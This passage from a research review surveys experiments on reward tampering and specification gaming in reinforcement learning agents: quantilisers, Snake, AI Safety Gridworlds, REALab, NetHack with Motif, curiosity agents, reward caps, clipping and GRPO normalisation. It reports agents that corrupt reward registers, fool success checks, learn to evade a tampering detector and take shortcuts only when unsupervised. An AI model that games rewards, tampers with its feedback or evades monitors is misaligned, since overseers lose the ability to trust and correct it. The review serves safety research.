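The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. Each goal tile gives a true reward of 0.9, and each empty tile gives 0.1. One corrupt tile gives an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The experiment compared quantilisers with ordinary Q-learning and with softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps per run. The table shows the average true reward. The last column gives a baseline, which is what an agent would earn by choosing at random among the goal tiles and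 the corrupt tile and then staying there.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, however many goal tiles there were. With four goal tiles, its observed reward averaged 0.92, about the same as the quantilisers', so a designer who watched only observed reward couldn't have told that the quantilisers were useful and Q-learning was not.

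The quantilisers' results vary a lot between runs, which the averages don't show, because each run mostly ends on a single tile. With four goal tiles, about one run in five should end on the corrupt tile and earn almost nothing. With only one goal tile, the two stricter quantilisers did far worse than a random choice would, and it isn't clear why. The regret formula doesn't guarantee better performance here, since it assumes that good states are common and most of these tiles give a reward of only 0.1.

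These experiments varied the number of honest alternatives but not the size of the corrupt reward or the chance of receiving it. The corrupt tile gave only 11 percent more reward than a goal tile. That was enough for Q-learning to favour it, since the agent had a million steps to find the tile and received the extra reward on every visit.

Once an option's reward passes the quantiliser's threshold δ, a higher reward doesn't make the agent any more likely to choose it. If the corrupt tile gave a reward of 10¹⁶ instead of 1, an agent with four goal tiles would still choose it one time in five. The chance of tampering depends on how many of the options above the threshold involve it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that such options may be rare, because wireheading may take a very deliberate sequence of actions.

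But the count depends on what the agent chooses between. A thousand different plans might all lead to the same hijacked sensor, so an agent that picked one of them at random would still reach it. To avoid this, the paper's general quantiliser chooses among the states that supply reward. To do so, it must estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state, which Everitt and colleagues say makes it unsuitable for practical use. In the shorter conference version, they nevertheless call quantilisation a "promising modification" of traditional reinforcement learning and the loss in performance "sometimes reasonable".

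### How much must a drug pay?

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked how large a reward has to be to tempt an agent. They used Snake, a game in which a snake moves around a board and grows each time it eats a seed. The game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself, so a longer snake is harder to steer. They added a "drug" that gives a reward k times as large as a seed's but makes the snake grow by u cells instead of one.

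They call a policy addictive if it takes the drug for the immediate reward even though this leaves the snake in a worse position for the rest of the game. They derive two conditions. On a board with n² cells and a snake that starts with length L₀, the first is

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀.

The right-hand side is the number of free cells, which is also the largest number of seeds the snake could ever eat. When this condition holds, the drug's extra reward is greater than everything the snake could lose later, so a reward maximiser should take the drug even if doing so ended the game. Under the second condition, k < u, the drug gives less reward than seeds do for each cell of growth, so a snake that filled the board by eating drugs would score less overall.

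The board in the experiments had 64 cells, the snake started with length 4, and γ was 0.9. With these values, the first condition requires k to be above 55. Behzadan and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning in three settings.

| Setting | Drug's reward (k) | Growth from drug (u) | (k − 1)/γ, which must exceed 60 | Is k below u? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug has no effect | 0 | 0 | Does not apply | Does not apply |
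| Weak drug | 1.5 | 4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Strong drug | 6 | 8 | 5.6 | Yes |

The paper says that the strong drug satisfies both conditions, but the drug misses the first by a factor of more than ten. No drug that satisfied both would be a good model of addiction on this board, because with k above 55, u would have to be at least 56, and a single dose would fill 56 of the 60 free cells. A snake that took it and then filled the last four cells with seeds would score within one seed's reward of the maximum.

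The first condition is so strict because it adds up future seeds without discounting them. Two random cells on this board are about five moves apart. If the snake eats a seed every five steps and γ is 0.9, all its future seeds together are worth only about 1.4 seeds now. A drug with k above about 2.4 would then be a better choice than a seed right next to the snake, even if the drug ended the game. The strong drug's k is well above 2.4. The weak drug would be the better choice only if it barely reduced the snake's future reward.

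The results are less clear than the theory. Behzadan and colleagues repeated training 20 times in each setting. Agents scored highest where the drug had no effect. Agents exposed to a working drug settled at lower scores, though those given the strong drug did better than those given the weak one. Both of these groups ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. A snake that ate whatever was nearest would do much the same. Behzadan and colleagues suggest that the agents may have become stuck in a mediocre policy, which better exploration could fix.

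The drug's reward may not have caused the lower scores, because the drug also made the snake grow by 4 or 8 cells at a time, which alone makes the game harder. The strong drug increased both reward and growth compared with the weak one, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Finding the reward at which addiction starts would require keeping u fixed and raising k in small steps.

The experiment is also only loosely related to wireheading. Behzadan and colleagues drew on a model of cocaine addiction by the neuroscientist David Redish. In that model, learning normally stops once the brain predicts a reward correctly, but the drug adds a surge that no prediction can cancel, so the value of taking it keeps rising. In their Snake game, however, the drug gives an ordinary reward that Q-learning can learn to predict. The reward process stays intact, so eating the drug is closer to gaming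 than to tampering.

### When success is unlikely

None of these studies varied the chance that tampering succeeds. *Satisfied, Not Solving* points out that in most earlier work, exploiting the reward channel was the best policy under the reward in use, and the question was whether agents would find it. In these worlds, a planner needed a long enough horizon to find it, and a trial-and-error learner needed enough steps.

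A small change to the AIXIjs maze would test whether an agent tampers when success is unlikely. The blue tile could work with probability p and otherwise end all reward. Since the dispenser gives 75 per step, the tile would be the better choice whenever p exceeded about 1 in 120 trillion, so an ideal planner should go for it even at one in a million. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, where tampering yields 1 and the alternative 0.9, the threshold would be 90 percent.

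The AIXIjs agent probably wouldn't behave like the ideal planner, because it estimates value by sampling. With a one-in-a-million chance of success, even if all 600 of its imagined futures crossed the blue tile, there would be only a 0.06 percent chance that any of them included a success, so the tile would nearly always look worthless. Occasionally one imagined success would make the tile look better than anything else in the maze, and the agent would take a step towards it. But the agent replans at every step, so it would almost certainly turn back on the next one. It would step onto the tile only if it imagined a success while already standing next to it.

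## What do neural-network agents do when they can tamper?

The planner in the AIXIjs maze could plan to use the blue tile because it already had a model of what the tile did. Most agents that learn with neural networks start with no such model and have to discover a way to tamper by chance. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of estimates that simple Q-learning keeps, so the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. In the experiments below, agents found ways to tamper in worlds built to test for it, and one agent found an exploit that nobody had planted.

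### A bucket that makes every tomato look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at Google's DeepMind, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds, each with two scores. One is the reward, which the agent receives. The other is a performance score, which the agent never sees and which measures how well it does what the experimenters want.

In the tomato-watering world, the agent waters a plant by walking onto its tile, and each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. One tile holds a bucket. When the agent steps there, it puts the bucket over its head and can no longer see any dry plants, so every plant looks watered and the agent gets the maximum reward. The performance score counts the plants that are actually watered.

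Standing under the bucket doesn't give the agent much more reward than watering the plants. If the agent returned to each plant every 20 steps, the plants would be watered about 76 percent of the time on average. Under the bucket, they appear to be watered 100 percent of the time, which gives the agent about a third more reward.

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each. A2C adjusts its policy directly, while Rainbow is an elaborate version of Q-learning with a neural network. Both agents earned high rewards but did poorly on the hidden performance score, because they modified their observations "instead of watering the tomatoes". To reduce noise, the researchers left the worst-performing quarter of the 20 runs out of their learning curves. If they judged performance by reward, they may have dropped some agents that never found the bucket.

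This exploit is very easy to find. The bucket is one tile on a small grid, so an agent moving at random will soon step on it, and the extra reward arrives immediately.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test could be called unfair, since nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes the bucket from, say, a switch that turns on a sprinkler and waters every plant at once. They reply that designers will make such mistakes in practice, and that they want agents to follow an objective in spirit and not to the letter. They don't blame the two algorithms, which weren't designed to solve this problem.

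Another world in the set tests whether agents behave differently when nobody is watching. A supervisor is present in half of all episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Taking a shortcut to the goal brings a 30-point penalty if the supervisor is present and no penalty otherwise. Both agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, which saved them a few steps worth 1 point each. If they couldn't have seen the supervisor, the shortcut would have lost them 15 points on average, more than the saved steps were worth.

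Other researchers have since rewritten some of these worlds as text for language models. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a similar world. A robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a simple sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. Hiding the dirt is closer to gaming than to tampering, because the sensor works as built.

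Osei's study is useful because the reward barely favours hiding dirt over delivering it to the bin. Across 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that always hides dirt ended with an average sensor score of 24.0, and one that always delivers it ended with 23.9. Yet a neural network trained on the sensor's reward, in a single fixed layout, hid two of the four patches of dirt, delivered none and ended with a sensor score of 23. (That score implies that three patches had disappeared from view, one more than Osei accounts for.) Osei points out that hiding dirt takes one action, whereas cleaning requires the agent to find the dirt, pick it up, go to the bin and drop it in. An agent may therefore learn to cheat because cheating is easier to discover, even when honest work would bring almost the same reward.

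### Rewards stored in blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world, also from DeepMind, that doesn't need a tile with a special effect like the bucket. It stores the reward in a "register", a physical object in the same room as the agent. Ordinary simulators instead send the reward through a channel outside the simulated world, where the agent can't reach it.

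The main type of register has two blocks, a base and an offset. The reward is the distance between them along one axis. To send a reward of 1, the simulator places the offset block one unit from the base block's original position. The agent's learning algorithm then reads the current distance between the blocks.

If the agent pushes the offset block 50 units further away, the next reading is about 50 too high. This corruption is temporary, because the simulator then puts the block back in place to send the next reward. If the agent instead carries the base block 50 units in the opposite direction, the corruption is permanent. Every later reading is 50 too high because the simulator keeps measuring from the base's original position.

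The agent can do this without a separate tamper action, because it can already move around and handle objects, and the blocks are objects. Tampering can also partly succeed here, unlike overwriting a memory location. An agent that bumps into a block and shifts it slightly in the right direction gets slightly more reward, so training can reinforce this behaviour long before the agent can carry a block across the room.

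In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained agents in this world on a task called Unlock Door. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan without tampering is to collect the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reward sent and the reward read ever differed by more than 10.

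| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent, reward sent through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Standard agent, reward sent securely | 6% | 14.8 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 2% | 14.4 |

The standard agent went straight to the blocks, carried them to new positions and ignored the apples. Its observed returns were in the thousands, roughly 300 times those of the agent with a secure reward, but its true return was about one small apple per episode.

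The 6 percent in the third row is a useful baseline. That agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so it presumably knocked into them by accident. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks undisturbed, and recommend comparing each agent with a baseline like this one.

The standard agent's tampering rate varied by 20 percentage points across three training runs, while the other agents' rates varied by less than 3 points. Uesato and colleagues think the unusually large returns made training unstable. Very large rewards can therefore make an agent's behaviour less predictable as well as make tampering more attractive.

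Of everything in these experiments, the detector comes closest to changing the odds of getting away with tampering. The researchers trained this separate neural network on labelled examples of tampering and honest behaviour. The agent lost reward in proportion to the detector's estimate of the probability of tampering, and the episode ended if that estimate passed 50 percent. When tested on a standard agent it had never seen, the detector caught every episode with tampering.

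An agent that could train against the detector took longer to start tampering, but eventually learned to evade it by spinning around between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the detector in 46 percent of episodes. A high detection rate measured on one agent is therefore weak evidence that the same detector will catch an agent that has learned to avoid it.

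How far ahead an agent looked also affected its tampering. Uesato and colleagues trained some agents on approval, a rating of each action that already accounts for its long-term consequences, so the agents only had to maximise the next rating. These agents collected apples until their route took them past a block, then picked it up. The Q-learning version tampered in 26 percent of episodes. Like the AIXIjs planner, which ignored the blue tile until it was within six steps, these agents tampered only when the opportunity was close. Another change, decoupled approval, reduced tampering further.

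REALab's designers set how easy tampering would be by placing light, movable blocks near the apples. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be more likely when an agent's task requires handling the things that carry its feedback, as when an assistant has to talk to the person who rates it. They also expect it to be more likely when a single action does a lot. An agent that issues high-level instructions might need only one instruction to tamper, while a robot would need thousands of small movements.

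### Hallucinating the oracle

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) is about helping agents explore NetHack, a difficult game in which the player descends through a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters. It was not designed to study tampering.

NetHack displays short text messages such as "The door opens." The researchers showed pairs of messages to Meta's language model Llama 2 and asked which one suggested better play. They trained a second network to turn these preferences into a reward for each message, then trained an agent on this reward combined with the ordinary reward for a task. To keep the agent from repeating one event forever, they divided each message's reward by the cube of the number of times it had appeared in the episode.

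One task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent received 50 points when the game's software detected the oracle next to it, and no points before that. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations. The Motif agent succeeded about 30 percent of the time, but when the researchers watched it play, they found "it almost never goes past the first level".

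It had learned to take a drug:

1. The agent stays alive on the first level, often for thousands of turns, until it meets a monster called a yellow mold.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which makes it hallucinate. Monsters now look like characters from other parts of the game.
3. It finds another monster and doesn't attack it, even if the monster attacks first.
4. If it survives and the drug hasn't worn off, the monster's appearance eventually changes to that of the oracle. The software sees what looks like the oracle and declares the task complete.

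Klissarov and colleagues don't report what share of the successes were hallucinated. It must have been nearly all of them, since the real oracle is at least five levels below where the agent spent its time.

The trick fools the check that awards the 50 points, rather than forging the messages that Llama 2 had judged. Under the 2021 definition it is input tampering, because the data the check receives no longer reflect whether the oracle is there, which is what matters for the task. The drug in the Snake experiments, by contrast, did not alter the reward process. *AI Finds A Way* includes the NetHack case among its 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour.

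The exploit is also unusual in that it often fails. The agent might never meet a yellow mold, might die in the second encounter, or might see a Yeti instead of the oracle until the drug wears off. It was still worth learning because both routes earn the same 50 points and the honest one succeeded even less often. To check whether the agent could do the task honestly, the researchers changed the rules so that success counted only when the agent was not hallucinating. It still found the oracle, but less often than before.

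An agent trained on the task reward alone never discovered the drug, presumably because it wasn't good enough at staying alive. When a reward based on Llama 2's preferences was added, agents learned to survive and fight, both sensible skills in NetHack, and this made it possible for them to find the drug. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour but produce bad behaviour when combined. In a related test, agents found the oracle much more consistently with preferences from the largest version of Llama 2 than with those from two smaller versions. If those successes were also mostly hallucinated, the larger model's better guidance made the exploit more common.

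Small changes could make the cheating disappear. When the researchers reworded the instructions to Llama 2 while keeping almost the same meaning, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. Someone who tested only that version would have seen no sign that the same method could produce an agent that cheats.

### The noisy television

Some agents receive a reward for curiosity in addition to, or instead of, a reward for a task. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents for being surprised. The basic form of this reward is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent had given to what happened, the same score that the surprise-seeking agent in AIXIjs used. In practice, they used a version based on the squared error of the model's prediction. Both versions are high in unfamiliar places, where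 predictions are poor, and fall as the model learns. Curiosity can help agents a lot with a task. In a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the last room, agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time.

Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Suppose there are 32 equally likely channels. Even a perfect model can give the next picture a probability of only 1/32, so every channel change brings a curiosity reward of about 3.5 (using natural logarithms), however many times the agent has done it before. The agent can therefore keep earning reward by changing channels without moving, while walking down a familiar corridor would bring it almost nothing.

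The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently, perhaps because they also received a reward for the task.

The noisy television is a borderline case of wireheading. The agent has a button that produces reward without helping with the task, much like Olds's rats. Burda and colleagues write that an agent which is itself the source of randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress". But the reward process is intact. The television shows a new picture, the model fails to predict it, and the reward correctly measures the error. On those grounds it is reward gaming, because the designers rewarded surprise as a proxy for exploration.

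As with the boat in CoastRunners, a better definition of the reward can help. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. An early solution was to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. Watching the television then brings no reward, because the agent can't get better at predicting random channels. Another approach makes the agent ignore anything it can't affect, such as leaves blowing in the wind. That doesn't work when the agent holds the remote control, because it can then change the picture.

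### Larger rewards and longer odds

Of these experiments, only REALab made tampering worth hundreds of times more than honest work. The size of the reward for tampering depended on how far an agent could move a block. The researchers didn't set that reward to different sizes and compare the results.

No deep reinforcement learning study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the size of a tampered reward or the chance that tampering succeeds. The closest, *Satisfied, Not Solving*, varied the penalty for each use of a tamper action in experiments with bounded rewards. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a related experiment in which agents solved a task in 20 of 20 runs without a penalty-free tamper action and in 4 of 20 with one.

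REALab would suit such a study. Experimenters could fix the blocks to the floor in most episodes, without any visible sign, and leave them loose in the rest. A failed attempt at tampering would use up the whole episode. If honest work earns 14.8 and successful tampering earns 300 times as much, tampering is the better plan when the blocks are loose in more than about 1 episode in 300. Raising that share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would show whether agents switch from apples to blocks near 1 in 300.

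How a neural-network agent behaves when it can tamper might depend on how its learning algorithm scales large rewards. For A2C, Leike and colleagues divided every reward by the largest reward available in a single step. A huge reward for tampering would then make honest rewards tiny, as it could for the AIXIjs planner. Burda and colleagues divided rewards by a running estimate of how much returns vary. With that method, honest rewards would stay a normal size until the agent first tampered successfully. The tampering reward would then shrink every honest reward that followed.

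Rainbow has a different limitation. As Leike and colleagues set it up, its network can't represent a return above 50, which would in effect cap the reward, although nobody chose the limit for that purpose. Suppose successful tampering returns a million, honest work returns 10 and a failed attempt returns nothing. Tampering then has the higher expected return if it succeeds more than once in 100,000 attempts. Rainbow would treat the million as 50, so it would favour tampering only if it succeeded more than 20 percent of the time.

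## Does capping the reward prevent tampering?

A cap raises the threshold probability, but this affects only an agent that compares its options and picks the best. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer tested whether a cap also protects an agent that learns by trial and error. He capped the total reward over an episode, not just the reward at each step, as Amodei and colleagues had suggested designers might need to do.

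### A reward for relieving needs

Metoyer used a homeostatic reward, loosely modelled on hunger. The agent earns reward by relieving three needs, which are to see something new, to pick up an object and to open a door. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and rises a little at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or using a door lowers the matching need to 0.

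The drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step,

reward = drive before the step − drive after it.

Relieving a need earns a positive reward, and letting the needs grow costs a little. Over an episode of T steps, every drive except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

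A sum of squares can't be negative, so the total can't exceed D₀, which is 0.75. With a discount factor γ below 1, the drives in between no longer cancel exactly. Each leaves a term of −(1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹D_t, which is never positive, so the limit still holds. The limit also holds no matter how the agent changes its needs, including by tampering.

The agents received this reward on top of a task reward of up to 1, which was larger the sooner they finished the task. Both tasks take place in small grid worlds where the agent sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it. In DoorKey, it has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps.

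### A button that satisfies every need

One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing in these tasks. Metoyer turned it into a tamper action that sets all three needs to 0. Tampering on the first step gives a reward of 0.75, the most the cap allows. Tampering again brings no overall gain. If needs grow by 1/160 per step, then 16 steps after tampering each need is at 0.1 and the drive is 0.03. The agent has lost 0.03 in reward over those steps, and tampering again only restores that 0.03.

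Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small updates. Each setting had 20 runs of two million steps. Metoyer counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes near the end of training. Some runs used advantage normalisation, which rescales the learning signal in each batch of experience to a standard size.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without the tamper action | Solved with it |
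|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Overall, agents solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the tamper action and 2 of 80 with it. Agents that received only the task reward, with normalisation on, solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the homeostatic reward helped a lot when agents couldn't tamper with it (20 of 20 at the slower growth rate), but was worse than adding no reward when they could (1 of 20).

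The cap seemed to prevent one kind of gaming. When Metoyer replaced the homeostatic reward with a fixed bonus for each event, with no limit on the total and normalisation off, agents in all 20 runs picked up objects over and over, about 297 times per episode. With the capped reward, no agent developed this habit when normalisation was off, but some did in DoorKey when it was on, even though it reduced their reward because their other needs stayed close to the maximum.

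### The best policy still finishes the task

An agent that never finishes the task can earn at most 0.75 in total. One that presses the button once and then takes a typical shortest route of 17 steps to the goal earns about 1.7. That total is 0.75 for the press plus about 0.97 for the task, minus about 0.03 lost as the agent's needs grow.

Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task, with rewards discounted. In every layout, and at every growth rate used in training, at least one route that finished the task earned more than 0.75. Where the agent could tamper, the best route tested included one or two button presses and earned at least 1.46.

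An exact calculation on a smaller grid, which left out the agent's need for new views, gave the same result. Under the best policy, the agent tampered once at the slower growth rate and twice at the faster one, then reached the goal. But tampering added only 0.012 to its return at the slower rate and 0.048 at the faster one. The gain is small because picking up the key and opening the door relieve the agent's needs anyway, so tampering mostly brings forward reward it would have earned a few steps later.

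This changes how to interpret the 2 in 80 result. In the tomato-watering world, the agent under the bucket had found the highest-reward policy, whereas here an agent that ignored the task earned less than half of the possible return. The cap had removed the incentive to abandon the task, as its supporters would expect, but PPO still failed to learn the task.

### Did the agents learn to tamper?

The agents' behaviour stayed close to random when they could tamper, so saying they learned to tamper would overstate the result. Entropy measures how random a policy is, and its maximum with seven actions is 1.946. At the end of training, the typical entropy in the four DoorKey settings was between 1.84 and 1.94 with the tamper action, compared with 0.07 to 1.14 without it.

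An agent choosing at random would press the button on 14 percent of steps. At the slower growth rate, the trained agents pressed it less often than chance, on 6 percent of steps with normalisation and 10 percent without. Agents for which the button did nothing pressed it on 8 percent of steps at the same growth rate without normalisation. The trained agents pressed it more often than chance only at the faster growth rate, on 27 percent of steps with normalisation and 19 percent without. They also made some progress with the task, picking up the key in most episodes but opening the door in only about one in six.

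They were still "satisfied", in that they collected 93 to 96 percent of the 0.75 available, after discounting. At the slower growth rate, however, an agent that picked all its actions at random would collect about 0.69, or 92 percent of the cap, even without counting the relief it got from exploring. The trained agents collected about 0.69 with normalisation and 0.71 without it, so two million steps of training hardly improved on chance.

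Metoyer offers an explanation but hasn't tested it. A random agent already gets nearly all of the capped reward, so it has little left to learn from that reward except when to press. Each press brings immediate relief, while a near-random agent rarely reaches the goal, so the many small rewards from pressing may affect learning more than the rare large reward for reaching the goal.

The training records fit this account. Agents reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had measurably improved at reaching it before their success declined. The others seem to have found the goal by accident and never learned from it. Turning normalisation off didn't help, but this is weak evidence about whether normalisation was to blame, because without it, agents trained on the task reward alone also failed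 to solve DoorKey in all 20 runs.

### Charging for each press

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed price from the reward for every press, at the slower growth rate and with normalisation on.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
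| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

On the small grid, the best policy stops pressing the button once the penalty for pressing exceeds 0.0114. Metoyer predicted that PPO agents would keep pressing well beyond that point, and that at a penalty of 0.1 they would still tamper in 17 of 20 runs and solve the task in 3. In the experiment, they tampered in 7 runs and solved the task in all 20, though they learned it more slowly than agents without the button.

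The jump may occur because random pressing stops being worthwhile once the penalty per press is large enough. With a penalty of 0.01, an agent that presses on one step in seven loses about 0.14 over a long episode, after discounting, which is less than the 0.69 it gains in relief. With a penalty of 0.1, it loses about 1.4, which is more than it gains, so training strongly discourages random pressing. By this reasoning, the change should come at a penalty near 0.05, but Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1.

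The price worked under favourable conditions. The experimenter detected every press, and the button could reset the needs but couldn't cancel the charge.

### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. Outsiders can't check when Metoyer wrote the predictions, but they probably weren't chosen to fit the results, because so many failed.

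Payoffs did not always predict what agents learned. Metoyer's formula for how tempting it is to drop and pick up the key repeatedly uses the growth rate, the discount factor and the weight of the homeostatic reward. When Metoyer lowered the discount factor to 0.95, the formula predicted that at most 2 of 10 agents would do this, but 7 did, the same number as before the change. Metoyer also predicted this habit in KeyCorridor. Agents there picked the key up repeatedly early in training, but almost all of them then stopped and solved the task.

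The study covers one learning algorithm on two small tasks, with a single setting for how strongly the algorithm encourages random behaviour. That setting could matter a great deal when policies are nearly random. The button was always available and always worked, so the results don't show how agents respond to a small chance of success. The software also missed every use of a door during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the world. I take the experiments as good evidence that a cap is not enough by itself, but weak evidence about how often caps fail.

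### Clipping

Designers have capped rewards for years, usually for reasons unrelated to tampering. The most familiar example is Atari games, where the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so that one learning rate would suit all the games. Researchers still do this. For example, *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains on clipped rewards and reports the raw scores.

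Clipping has a drawback even when there is no tampering. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that clipping prevents the agent from distinguishing a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000.

Clipping limits the gain from tampering only if the agent tampers with the reward before it is clipped. *Reward Wrappers*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library Gymnasium, describes a function that clips the reward after the simulated world returns it and before the learning code receives it. If an agent exploits a bug in a game to add a million points to its score, this function, with an upper limit of 1, reduces the million to 1. If the agent can write to the memory where the learning code keeps its rewards, the function doesn't limit what it writes, because the clipping has already happened. An agent that can edit the function can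 remove the limit.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) places the cap late for this reason. It imagines a paperclip-making agent whose reward comes from a sensor that counts paperclips. The agent could tamper with the sensor, or with the part of its computer where the count arrives, and set the count to something like 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even a 1 percent chance of success would then make tampering very attractive. The proposed reward is

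reward = min(M, count),

where M is a high estimate of honest production, such as 5,000. The reward function applies the limit when it reads the count, after both points where the agent might interfere. With a discount factor of 0.99, tampering can then never return more than 500,000.

The paper says that such a cap will be enough "in some cases", and adds alarms around the sensor and the computer. Because the cap sets a known maximum return from tampering, designers can choose a penalty that outweighs it. If tampering has a 99 percent chance of escaping the alarms and the penalty is 200 times the maximum return, the average penalty for tampering is twice that maximum. But a very large penalty also gives the agent a reason to divert resources to defending the alarmed areas against anyone who might set off an alarm, which could endanger bystanders.

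Clipping each step's reward also lets the agent collect that reward more often. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost worth up to 1,600 points counts as 1 after clipping. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that the agent therefore learns to maximise how often it is rewarded, not the sum of its rewards. If honest play earns a clipped reward of 1 every 50 steps and tampering earns 1 at every step, then with a discount factor of 0.99, honest play returns about 2 and tampering returns 100. If a failed attempt ends all reward, a 2 percent chance of success makes tampering worthwhile. The agent would gain still more if tampering also kept it running for longer. Metoyer's reward doesn't have this weakness, because its limit applies to the whole episode.

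### Normalisation

Normalisation rescales rewards or returns by how much they have varied so far, so it sets no fixed limit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on a small language model trained to score highly with a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings. This is a case of gaming, not tampering. The paper measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before this training, adjusting for length.

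| Treatment of the reward | Answers preferred |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Divided by its running standard deviation, after subtracting the running average | 0.03% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% |
| Passed through an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1 | 70.8% |

The clipping probably failed because its ceiling rose with the running average, which increased as the model found answers with higher scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking.

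Normalisation can limit how far one enormous reward shifts the policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues designed a method that, with a typical setting, never lets a rescaled return exceed 100. If all earlier returns were close to 0 and tampering then returns a million, the method turns the million into about 100, but also shrinks the difference between honest returns of 0 and 1 to 0.0001. Dividing every return by the same number doesn't change which is the largest, so tampering still looks best.

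Something similar happens in GRPO, an algorithm that developers commonly use to train language models. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO gives each answer an advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose that in a group of eight answers, one gets a reward of a million through tampering, three are correct and receive 1, and four are wrong and receive 0. The tampered answer has an advantage of about 2.65, and the other seven all have about −0.38, so training discourages correct answers as much as wrong ones. In practice, the reward is often already capped because an automatic checker marks each answer 1 or 0, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes. The tampered answer and the three correct ones then all have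 an advantage of 1, and the wrong answers have −1. The cap stops training from discouraging correct answers, but training still reinforces tampering exactly as much as honest success.

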